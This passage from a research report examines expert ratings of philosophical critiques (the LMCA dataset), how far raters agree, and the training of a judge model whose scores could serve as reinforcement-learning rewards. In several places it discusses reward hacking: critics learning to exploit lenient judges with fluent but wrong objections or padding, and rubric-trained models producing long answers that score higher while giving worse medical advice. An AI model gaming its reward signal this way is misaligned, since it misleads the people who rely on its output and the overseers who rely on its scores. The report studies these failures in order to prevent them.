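The raters found that they often couldn't separate centrality from strength. Suppose a critic shows that approval voting, in which voters may approve of several candidates, fails some criterion, and wrongly calls that criterion extremely important. One rater may think the critique targets the claim that approval voting is a good system, and give it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another may think it targets the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give it a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. The product is 0.1 in both cases, so the researchers compare only the products, which measure how far the critique refutes the whole position.

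Several rules in the rubric keep empty objections from scoring well. A critique that only says the position doesn't justify its claims should generally get a strength of 0. Appeals to authority add nothing, and neither do points that are "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position obviously knows them already. If the position is ambiguous, the rater mainly considers the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

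These rules would separate the two critiques of the honesty proposal described earlier. The objection that existing evaluations may not measure honesty has a centrality near 1, and its strength depends on the reasons the critic gives. The mistaken objection about memorised results gets a product near 0 if the rater notices that the proposal already rules it out.

The product would still make a poor reward by itself. Under the rubric, adding a failed objection usually leaves the product unchanged, so a critique with one sound argument and nine bad ones scores as well as the sound argument alone. This matches the break-even model with no penalty, so any penalty for failed objections has to come from the ratings for correctness and single issue, or from the overall rating. For the overall rating, the rater starts from the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Good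 writing and insight might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a muddled and mistaken text might get only 0.5.

### A fluent critique that experts rejected

One position text in LMCA claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, to reach a conclusion about what people should do from purely factual premises. Many philosophers since David Hume have thought this impossible. A critique grants that the argument is logically valid but objects that its first premise already contains an "ought", so the premises are not purely factual.

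The experts gave this critique overall ratings between 0 and 0.05, while a language model gave it 0.9. The model also gave it full marks for clarity, for keeping to a single issue and for having no dead weight, and praised it for recognising the hidden "ought".

The objection is the standard reply to arguments of this kind, so it is easy to write and easy to believe. But it only works if the premise is a claim about what people should do. The sentence "the committee ruled that the chairman ought to resign" contains the word "ought" but only reports a fact about the committee. A judge has to go back to the position text to work out which kind of claim the premise is. Rating clarity, dead weight and single issue takes much less of this work, and a fluent critique can do well on all three while being wrong.

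There are other cases like the is–ought critique. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that, in one test, an untrained judge model gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the worst model-written critiques, compared with 10% of equally bad human-written ones.

### Comparing a judge with the experts

Squared error, the usual way to compare two sets of numbers, works badly here. In the first version of the dataset, the average overall rating was a bit over 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique that average. Squared error rewards a judge for knowing that most critiques are poor, and for playing safe with ratings closer to the middle of the scale.

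One alternative, the weighted pairwise ranking error, scores the judge only on the order in which it puts two critiques of the same position. If the judge gets the order wrong, the loss is the difference between the experts' overall ratings of the two critiques. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02, and reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.8. A tie gives half the loss of a reversal. The error is the average of these losses.

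A second measure uses all seven ratings. With Δ for the difference between the judge and the expert, it is

L = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|.

If the expert rated clarity below 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.5|Δclarity|, because there is little point in rating the strength of an unintelligible objection. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used this loss with a part of LMCA that contains 763 human-written critiques.

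The current leaderboard uses a third measure, the LMCA score, which the research group Epoch AI describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A judge's general harshness or leniency doesn't affect the correlation. This suits GRPO, where harshness applied equally to every critique cancels out.

### Are arguments easier to rate than conclusions?

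The best evidence that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, the thesis behind LMCA, comes from a test on 52 critiques of 19 position texts. Cooper, Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alex Kastner rated all 52. Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and some more in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique, not merely because others disagreed.

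Measured by the seven-part loss, the raters' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the average of everyone's final ratings, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. Even in their first ratings, the raters erred less on the order of the critiques, with weighted ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024.

These numbers are slightly too favorable to the panel, because each rater's final ratings are part of the average. Comparing pairs of raters on the larger sets of critiques they both rated is a stricter test. Against Cooper's first ratings, Oesterheld's had a loss of 0.139 on 209 critiques, Nguyen's 0.151 on 103 and Kastner's 0.159 on 127. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had losses of 0.20 to 0.21 on the same three sets. The experts were closer to Cooper than the model was, but not by a huge margin.

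Many of the differences between raters seem to have been slips, so the discussion may have corrected mistakes rather than just brought people into line. Before Cooper saw any other person's ratings, she rechecked most of her own, which cut her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see the best models' ratings while rechecking, but thought they helped little compared with checking again. The improvement is not independent evidence, because her ratings count towards the average and she took part in the meetings, although she made the changes before any colleague could have put pressure on her.

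The large disagreements arose mostly because raters read the position or the critique differently, or had different views on how much detail a refutation needs, though some were about substance. Large gaps in correctness ratings were often easy to close, because raters had estimated the share of true statements by eye and got it wrong.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was over a critique of the argument that only active interference by others can make people unfree, so lack of money doesn't. The objection is that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed by the government at birth, it is odd to call only the first free to walk. Three raters gave this critique at least 0.70 overall and at least 0.90 for correctness. The fourth gave it 0.35 overall and 0.34 for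 correctness.

The third disagreement was about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes compulsory relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choice, so the rating depends on how far the proposal already takes the objection into account.

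The raters agreed closely on the strength of at least one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, as the thesis predicts. A proper test would compare the spread of the ratings with the spread of the same people's opinions on the conclusions, but the agreement figures cover only the ratings.

The example of the missing legs also shows where the thesis is weakest. The critique is an intuition pump, a case designed to draw out an intuition, and anyone who has the intuition needs little further argument to accept the conclusion. A similar problem arises when a position openly rests on a contested view, such as that God exists, and the critique simply denies that view. The raters acknowledge that they can't rate such a critique without judging the view itself. Raters should agree more easily when the dispute is about whether a conclusion follows or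 what a text assumes.

Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the best possible judge would get an LMCA score of about 85, with noise in the human ratings accounting for the rest. By a standard result in measurement theory, if every rating is the true quality plus independent noise, a perfect judge's correlation with single ratings is the square root of the correlation between two raters. A ceiling of 0.85 therefore corresponds to two raters who correlate at about 0.72. A judge model that scored well above the ceiling would probably be reproducing the raters' habits, including any unrelated to quality.

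### One main rater and a small panel

Because Cooper rated almost everything, a judge model trained on LMCA largely learns to predict one person's ratings. The researchers respond that others have checked her ratings, in the rating test and in the larger overlaps. This is a good answer to the worry that her ratings are eccentric by her colleagues' standards, but it doesn't show whether those standards are right.

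The panel is small, and four of its six members belong to the team that made the dataset. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews 103 datasets of rated arguments and finds that agreement is generally moderate, which the datasets' creators commonly attribute to the task being subjective. The review argues that several ratings of the same argument can be valid and that datasets should preserve the differences. It also shows that little is usually known about the raters. Only three of the datasets recorded raters' political views. In three, the creators excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others, which makes high agreement easy to get. LMCA does keep individual ratings, so users can see where the panel disagreed.

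A small experiment in *The Moral Debater* (2022) gives weak evidence that like-minded people agree more when ranking arguments. Agreement among its six participants, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.29 overall, 0.35 among the liberals and 0.51 among the conservatives. However, W tends to be higher in smaller groups even when nobody agrees more. If three participants were liberal and three conservative, the average correlation between two participants' rankings was about 0.15 in the whole group, 0.03 among the liberals and 0.27 among the conservatives. Only the conservatives would then have agreed more than the whole group did, and with three people that may be chance.

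The LMCA raters accept that a different panel might have produced different results. They say they tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, and that differing intuitions caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations. But an intuition that all six raters share would cause no disagreement, so we can't tell from their experience how much the ratings depend on such intuitions.

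Interpretation was a problem even under ideal conditions. One of the position texts is a blog post by Oesterheld about a question in anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world. The raters debated what its main conclusion was, even though Oesterheld was on the panel. Another text argues that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of it relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is bad for some particular person. That view is attractive at first sight but faces well-known objections, and the raters sometimes disagreed about how much they should count against the critique.

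Some model-written critiques posed a separate problem for raters because they made a correct point and then gave an example showing that the model hadn't understood it. Raters disagreed on how much credit the correct point deserved. A generous rater could reward a critic in training for making correct points it doesn't understand.

As remedies, the researchers propose using position texts that contain more of the background, and positions that can only be refuted at some length. Raters can easily read an obvious point into a vague critique, but it is much harder to read in a sophisticated point. Both changes seem useful for a training set too, though longer texts take longer to rate.

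### Reviews of reviews at NeurIPS 2022

A much larger study gives a less favourable picture of expert ratings. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to evaluate the reviews of submitted papers. The 7,740 volunteers included authors, reviewers, the meta-reviewers who oversee reviewers, and outside reviewers who had not handled the paper. They completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. In each evaluation, they scored the review from 1 to 7 overall and on a five-point scale for understanding, coverage, support for claims and constructiveness.

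The study included a randomised trial on the length of reviews. The researchers chose ten reviews and padded each by repeating headings as introductory sentences, restating the summary and copying in parts of the paper's abstract. The padding raised the average length from 268 to 755 words but added no new criticism. They gave each of 458 outside reviewers and meta-reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review.

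The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56 points. The effect was largest for coverage, at 0.83 points on the five-point scale, but evaluators also rated the padded reviews higher for understanding and for how well they supported their claims. Meta-reviewers also scored the padded reviews higher, by 0.39 points.

Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model to the rest of their data that treats each score as the sum of the review's quality, the evaluator's general leniency and one-off noise. The model puts the standard deviation of quality at about 0.76 points. Padding therefore raised scores by almost three quarters of a standard deviation of real quality, which is a lot for text that any language model can easily produce. LMCA raters have an explicit dead-weight score to direct their attention to padding, but nobody has run the same trial on them.

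Authors also favored reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had evaluated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were of similar length, and other evaluators thought them about equally good, but authors scored the rejecting review 1.4 points lower. A critic trained on authors' ratings would quickly learn to write favorable reviews.

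The researchers measured disagreement by taking pairs of evaluators who had both scored the same two reviews and checking whether they put the reviews in the same order. Excluding ties, evaluators disagreed in 28% to 32% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, whereas random ordering would give 50%. By the formula at the start of this section, a disagreement rate of 30% means that each evaluator orders about 82% of pairs correctly if their errors are independent. The padding result shows that the errors aren't fully independent.

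Ratings of reviews still have some value. Goldberg and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which reviewers read a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws. Editors rated the reviews without being asked to count flaws, and they tended to give somewhat higher ratings to reviewers who had reported more flaws.

### Why the two studies differ

Correlation ceilings allow a rough comparison of the NeurIPS and LMCA ratings. In the NeurIPS model, if the variance of quality is 1, the variance of leniency among outside reviewers is 0.44 and the variance of the noise is 1.47. The scores of two such evaluators rating the same reviews would correlate at 1/(1 + 0.44 + 1.47), or about 0.34, compared with about 0.72 for LMCA. The corresponding ceilings are 0.59 and 0.85. The average of about five NeurIPS evaluators would match one LMCA rating, but averaging would not remove a bias that all five share,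 such as the bias towards longer reviews.

Part of the gap probably comes from the material rather than the raters. LMCA mixes strong critiques with many nearly worthless ones, and raters can easily agree on which are which. The NeurIPS reviews were all written by reviewers the conference had chosen, so they presumably varied less in quality. If the noise in LMCA ratings stayed the same but the standard deviation of true quality were halved, the correlation between two raters would fall from 0.72 to 0.39 and the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.63, almost the NeurIPS level.

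The same thing happens in training, where GRPO compares several critiques that one model has written for one text. When these are close in quality, as they often will be, agreement on a varied dataset overstates how reliably a rater, or a judge model imitating one, can pick the best of them. Similarly, the LMCA raters sometimes could find no concrete reason for differences of up to 0.3 in the middle of the scale.

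Another difference is that an LMCA critique usually makes one objection, while a conference review contains a summary, praise, several objections and questions. Someone rating a review has to combine these into a single score, and people weigh them differently.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, removed this difficulty by splitting reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 single criticisms. Forty-five scientists from the papers' subfields rated them. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated, then, if it was, whether it was significant, and finally whether it came with enough evidence. A second scientist rated 908 of them. The two raters agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, but on significance, which had three levels, in only 59.9%.

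Even the first figure is less reassuring than it looks. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who said "correct" nearly every time would agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_a − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. For correctness κ was 0.28, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be very low when one answer is much more common than the other. On that measure agreement was 0.82.

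For training a critic, though, the less common answer, "not correct", matters more. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, the figures imply that when one marked a criticism as incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. Some of this disagreement must be due to the instructions, which told raters to choose "not correct" at the slightest doubt. But these were specialists judging single points about scientific papers, where the facts are easier to check than in philosophy, and they still mostly disagreed about which objections were wrong.

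So single criticisms and matched expertise aren't enough to produce LMCA's level of agreement. Detailed instructions may help. In *TADDLE* (2026), two annotators scored 90 peer reviews on a five-point scale and were within one point of each other 96.7% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily, was 0.73. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) first used an earlier study's guidelines, under which two experts reached agreement of only 0.46 on overall quality. It then introduced new guidelines with six separate dimensions. Agreement reached 0.97 for stance, objectivity and readability, but a rater can judge those without knowing whether any of the review's objections are right.

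LMCA's long rubric, its unhurried raters and their shared background probably all contribute to its higher agreement, but no study has varied them one at a time. A better rubric and more time should make ratings more accurate. The shared background is more worrying because a common outlook can raise agreement without improving accuracy, and it may have done so here.

### What a label costs

The scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours, an average of nine and a half minutes per criticism, or a little over seven minutes per rating if second ratings count separately. This includes the time they spent getting to know the papers, which they could spread over dozens of criticisms.

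If an LMCA rating takes ten minutes on average, which is a guess within the reported range, the 2,140 ratings took about 357 hours, or 15 minutes per critique. The labels from the rating test took far longer per critique. The six raters' 274 first ratings would have taken about 46 hours at the same rate, and the meetings took about 45 hours of their combined time if all six attended throughout. Together, that is about an hour and three quarters for each of the 52 critiques. At an assumed $100 an hour, an ordinary label costs about $24 and a label that the panel has discussed costs about $175.

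Rereading looks like a better use of time. If a second look takes as long as the first, it adds ten minutes, and it cut the gap between Cooper's ratings and the panel's final average by more than a third. A second rater with a different background would cost about the same and might expose errors that rereading can't. For a dataset meant to train critics, it may make sense to have one careful person rate everything twice and spend the remaining money on outsiders, whose disagreements would show which labels depend on the panel's outlook.

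Experts work too slowly for a panel to score a critic's output during training. A modest run of 1,000 steps with 64 critiques per step needs 64,000 scores. At ten minutes each, that is more than 10,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work for one expert, and training would have to wait for the scores at every step. Experts can realistically label a few thousand critiques, and a judge model has to score the rest.

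## Training judge models on expert ratings

A judge model that scores tens of thousands of critiques should be cheap to run and give the same critique the same score every time. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026), the LMCA team tried to build such a judge by training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on expert ratings of a few hundred critiques.

### Reducing a judgement to one digit

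When a model takes the LMCA test, it normally writes out its reasoning and then gives a rating. The rating varies between attempts, so the testers average several, which takes a lot of compute. It is also hard to train a model to do this better, because the obvious method requires examples of good reasoning. The LMCA raters mostly left numbers with few comments, and writing out exemplary reasoning for each critique would take them much more work than rating it.

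The team therefore did without the reasoning. Qwen reads the position text and the critique and answers with a single digit from 0 to 9. Before a language model produces a digit, it computes a probability for each candidate, and the judge's rating is the expected value

rating = (1/9) Σ k p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of digit k among the ten digits. Dividing by 9 puts the result on LMCA's scale from 0 to 1. The calculation involves no random sampling, so the same input always gets the same rating.

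Skipping the reasoning made Qwen's ratings only slightly worse. In a small trial before any training, its weighted pairwise ranking error was 0.1082 with the single digit and 0.0997 with written reasoning, averaged over three attempts. (For scale, random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version of LMCA.) The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic, which had an error of 0.0651 without reasoning and 0.0501 with it. That comparison is rougher because Opus's probabilities aren't available, so the team turned off its extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers.

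### The loss function

The simplest way to train the judge would be to push its expected value towards the expert's rating. But very different distributions can have the same expected value. If the expert's rating is halfway up the scale, a judge that puts half its probability on the lowest rating and half on the highest gets a perfect score.

The team instead trained the whole distribution. For an expert rating r, the target is a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on r:

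q(k) = exp(−(k − 9r)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(j − 9r)²/2σ²),

and training minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the judge's distribution,

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k).

With r = 0.5 and an illustrative width of σ = 1, the target puts about 35% probability on each of the digits 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, and nearly all the rest on 2 and 7. The table gives the loss for four possible judges.

| Judge's distribution | Expected rating | Loss |
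|---|---|---|
| Identical to the target | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Same shape, one digit higher | 0.61 | 1.92 |
| Same shape, two digits higher | 0.72 | 3.42 |
| 49% on 0, 49% on 9, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 5.99 |

Training on the expected value alone would treat the first and last judges as equally good. The last judge's rating is also fragile, because moving ten percentage points of probability from digit 0 to digit 9 raises it by 0.1, whereas moving them from 4 to 5 raises it by only about 0.01. The bell curve suits noisy labels because, as the two middle rows show, it penalizes a near miss only slightly, which is reasonable when the expert could easily have given a slightly different number.

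### Results on held-out critiques

The team trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained on each split for three epochs, or passes through the training set. The trained judge beat the untrained one on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both wrote out their reasoning and had three attempts averaged.

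Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the team trained a second judge for twelve epochs, with a quarter of the training positions set aside for validation. This left 262 critiques to train on instead of 343, but the errors on the test set still fell a long way:

| Critiques in the test set | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
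| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer training roughly halved the error in English. The judge kept improving on critiques it had not seen, even though by then it reproduced its training ratings almost exactly, which often means that a model has memorised its examples, including any mistakes. But this result comes from one split, and the team reports no twelve-epoch results for the other four. The errors also can't be compared with the LMCA score's ceiling of 85, because that ceiling is based on a correlation.

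Even so, this is a large gain from very little data. At the $24 per label assumed earlier, 343 rated critiques cost roughly $8,000. The team concludes that models can already judge conceptual arguments better than they do when simply asked, and that a few ratings are enough to bring out this ability.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) found that this kind of training, on labelled examples, helps judge models less on tasks where more of the examples require reasoning. Rating a philosophical objection seems to require a good deal of reasoning, so this finding is a reason for caution. The team may be right that Qwen already had the ability and only needed to learn how experts use the scale. But Qwen may instead have learned a shortcut that works on LMCA without assessing the argument.

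### What changed for the worst critiques

Most of the improvement was in scoring low-quality critiques, which were mainly written by models. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below, 58 of them by models and 42 by people. The untrained judge gave the model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. It scored about 17 of the model-written critiques (29%) and about 4 of the human-written ones (10%) at 0.9 or above. The trained judge scored none of the 100 that high.

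The zero is less informative than it looks, because a judge that had only learned to give lower scores would also stop giving 0.9 to junk. Most LMCA critiques are poor, so training on them teaches a judge to score lower in general. The bell curve also pulls ratings away from the ends of the scale. With the illustrative width used above, a judge that matched its target exactly would give a perfect critique only 0.94. The fall in ranking error is better evidence, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

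A small error rate also matters more in training than in testing. If the trained judge gave a high score to one in a hundred worthless critiques, a test on 100 worthless critiques would have a better than one in three chance of finding no errors. If a critic then wrote 64 worthless critiques, there would be about a 47% chance that at least one got a high score.

The improvement on junk critiques may help most early in training, when the critic still writes many of them. Later, the judge has to choose between critiques that are all fairly good, and the gains there were smaller.

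### Style, selection or substance

The untrained judge overrated bad critiques by models more often than equally bad critiques by people, perhaps because it mistook fluency and confidence for quality. If so, training may have taught it only to distrust the way models write. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that such shortcuts would probably work on LMCA, because critiques by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. Although the raters did not see who had written each critique, they could often tell.

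The other explanation is how the team collected the critiques. They had models write a large number, had their best judge models rate them, and added to LMCA critiques on which those judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final choice by hand. A bad critique was therefore more likely to get into LMCA if a judge model had rated it highly. The team thinks this selection was fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques for their effect on Qwen in particular. Even so, 29% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary bad critiques by models.

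An ordinary sample may be the wrong comparison for predicting what happens in training, though. Reinforcement learning also selects critiques that a judge rates highly, and it does so over thousands of steps, using the judge that supplies the reward. A trained critic might therefore produce more misleading critiques than the ones that fooled LMCA's early judges.

To test the style hypothesis, the team rewrote the critiques in different words. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one, so it had not simply memorised phrases from the training set. Both judges gave the rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. This suggests that the untrained judge's high scores for the model-written junk were not due to the wording, unless the new versions were just as fluent.

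Translation into Mandarin is a harder test because it removes all English phrasing. On two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse than the untrained judge on the translations. This was probably because training was short, since after twelve epochs the error on the one split tested was almost as low in Mandarin as in English.

Neither check rules out cues that survive rewording and translation, as the team acknowledges. Length, the number of points and the type of objection would all survive both. If long critiques in LMCA are usually good, a judge can score well by preferring long critiques in any language.

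LMCA contains two critiques that such a judge would find hard to tell apart. In the is–ought argument described earlier, the first premise is that one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline", and the second is that all her beliefs are true. Experts rejected the critique that the first premise contains an "ought". Another critique begins in almost the same words but places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true already commits the author to her views on what people should do. Experts rated that critique between 0.95 and 1.

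The two critiques make the same type of objection in similar language but differ mainly in whether they are right. The second is longer, so a judge that understood neither could still do better by favoring length. A larger set of such pairs, matched for length, would test judgment of substance much more directly than paraphrasing does. Another useful test would be to show the judge each critique next to a position text it wasn't written about. A judge that assesses the argument should then give almost every critique a very low rating.

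### Counterexamples that only the model accepts

Research on another kind of conceptual criticism suggests how a judge without such training might perform. Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong, then repair the definition and look again. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this for 20 concepts. Each game starts with a philosopher's simple definition, for example that a friend is a person you like who also likes you. One copy of a model writes a counterexample, another revises the definition, and the cycle repeats.

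Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written while playing both roles. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. A person's verdict differed from the model's in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those the model had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

If the human verdicts are correct, these figures mean that the judge accepts about 88% of valid counterexamples and 47% of invalid ones, so the break-even model has roughly t = 0.88 and f = 0.47. A critic then gains on average from submitting invalid counterexamples unless the penalty for a rejected one exceeds about 0.89. A penalty of 1 would be just enough if the critic chose its invalid counterexamples at random, but training would push it towards the kinds that the judge usually accepts, and those would require a higher penalty.

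One such example concerns the concept of a game. Opus had offered children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't regard make-believe without rules as a game. Opus accepted it, saying that developmental psychologists and game theorists widely classify such play as a game. The LMCA rubric would give no credit for this appeal to experts.

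The usual agreement statistics don't show this leniency. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 between Opus and the majority of the human raters, and 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans. This comparison favours Opus because the majority verdict is less noisy than any one person's, but Opus's kappa with individual raters was still between 0.23 and 0.46. By this measure, Opus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, even though almost all of its disagreements were on the lenient side.

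Uniform leniency would do less harm in a judge that gave graded scores, since it cancels out in GRPO. Opus's ratings of each counterexample's importance, on a scale from 1 to 5, correlated at 0.59 with the humans' combined ratings. So its ratings partly separated better counterexamples from worse ones, even though it accepted too many. Opus was also judging its own work, which may have made it more lenient, and a judge built on the same model as the critic could have the same problem.

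In Drucker and Mahowald's longer games, a mixture of three older models played for 50 rounds. The instructions required a counterexample in every round, so the critic could not say that the definition was good enough. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, while their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, and the share that were valid was probably lower, since Opus is lenient. The reviser kept adding exceptions for faults that mostly didn't exist. Using revisions to score critiques has this problem when no verifier checks the result.

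### Rating critiques that no expert has seen

LMCA's ratings cover existing critiques, but a critic in training writes new ones. Cooper and colleagues have a method for rating these without training the judge further. Suppose a position text already has three rated critiques, and model A writes a fourth. Model B is given the rubric and the first three critiques with their ratings, then rates the new one. This is few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few worked examples before it does a task.

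The rated examples can give the judge information it lacks. If the three include the failed objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise, which experts rated close to zero, model B should mark down a new critique that repeats the mistake. The examples also show how harshly the experts rate and how much they think the position text takes for granted.

They help much less with an objection that none of the three critiques raises. Model B then has to assess it unaided, and a critic rewarded for high scores has an incentive to look for such objections. Some of these original objections will be correct, but others will be wrong.

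The method also works only for positions that have rated critiques. In the first version of LMCA, 279 of the 442 positions had two or more. An expert would need half an hour per position to give three ratings at ten minutes each, and the judge could then score any number of new critiques of that position. This makes a training set of several hundred positions feasible.

Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as "fairly accurate" but give no figure, so it is unclear whether the few-shot judge could distinguish between several critiques of similar quality by the same model, as GRPO would require. Their Conceptual Reasoning Index scores models only on judging arguments, not yet on writing them.

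Nobody had trained a critic against the Qwen judge when the team published it. The team calls training one the natural next step and expects judge hacking, where the judge's score rises but real quality doesn't, to be a major challenge. No such critic appears to have been published since. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, published a month later, used LMCA only to check whether training models to avoid risk had changed their conceptual reasoning.

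For a first experiment, the team could train a critic against the judge, then have an expert rate 100 of its critiques mixed with 100 from the same model before training, without knowing which were which. At ten minutes each, the ratings would take only about 33 hours. If expert ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.3, this sample would be enough to detect a change of roughly 0.1 in average quality. Comparing the expert's ratings with the judge's scores for the same 200 critiques would show how much of the critic's apparent improvement the expert could confirm.

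## Training experiments with rubric rewards

The LMCA team's judge model gives each critique a single score. A rubric splits that judgement into smaller questions, such as whether the critique addresses a specific claim. Developers already use rubrics as rewards in medicine, writing and research planning, but mostly to train models that write answers or plans rather than critiques.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

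Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the standard method. Every task has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight w. A judge model reads the response and gives a verdict c of 1 or 0 on each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are errors the response has to avoid, have a weight of 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important criterion, one optional criterion and one pitfall, for a total weight of 3.9. A response that misses one essential criterion but meets all the others scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. A response that meets both essential criteria and nothing else scores 0.51.

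This weighted sum is called explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, so the judge determines how much a missed criterion matters. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways on medical and scientific questions, and implicit aggregation did better overall. They consider fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret. Using the same list of criteria for every question did worse than using criteria specific to each question.

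They also compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. They trained the model on 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Source of the reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
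| Model's rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with training on a plain rating, adding only a rubric raised the HealthBench score by about 8 points, adding only a reference answer raised it by about as much, and adding both raised it by 12. So the rubric's structure and its writer's knowledge both help. HealthBench favours models trained on rubrics, because it also scores answers by rubric. The rubric reward's relative advantage over a plain rating was up to 31% on HealthBench, but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

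### When easy criteria outweigh the decisive one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how rewarding a weighted sum of rubric scores (explicit aggregation) can mislead. The researchers trained models this way on medical questions, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness was the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. In a 4-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers also became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

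The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recomputing the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

With the same criteria, giving credit for a related group only when the answer met all of them recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. The researchers' full method, ProRubric, also gives no credit for a group if the answer makes a serious error that the rubric names, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but the untrained model still gave much more appropriate answers. A language model, not a physician, scored both measures.

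The most important criterion for a critique is whether its objection is correct. Quoting the text, explaining the problem clearly and suggesting a remedy are all easier than being correct, and if the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria, points for these can make up for a false objection. A rubric for critics should therefore give no points for them when the objection is false.

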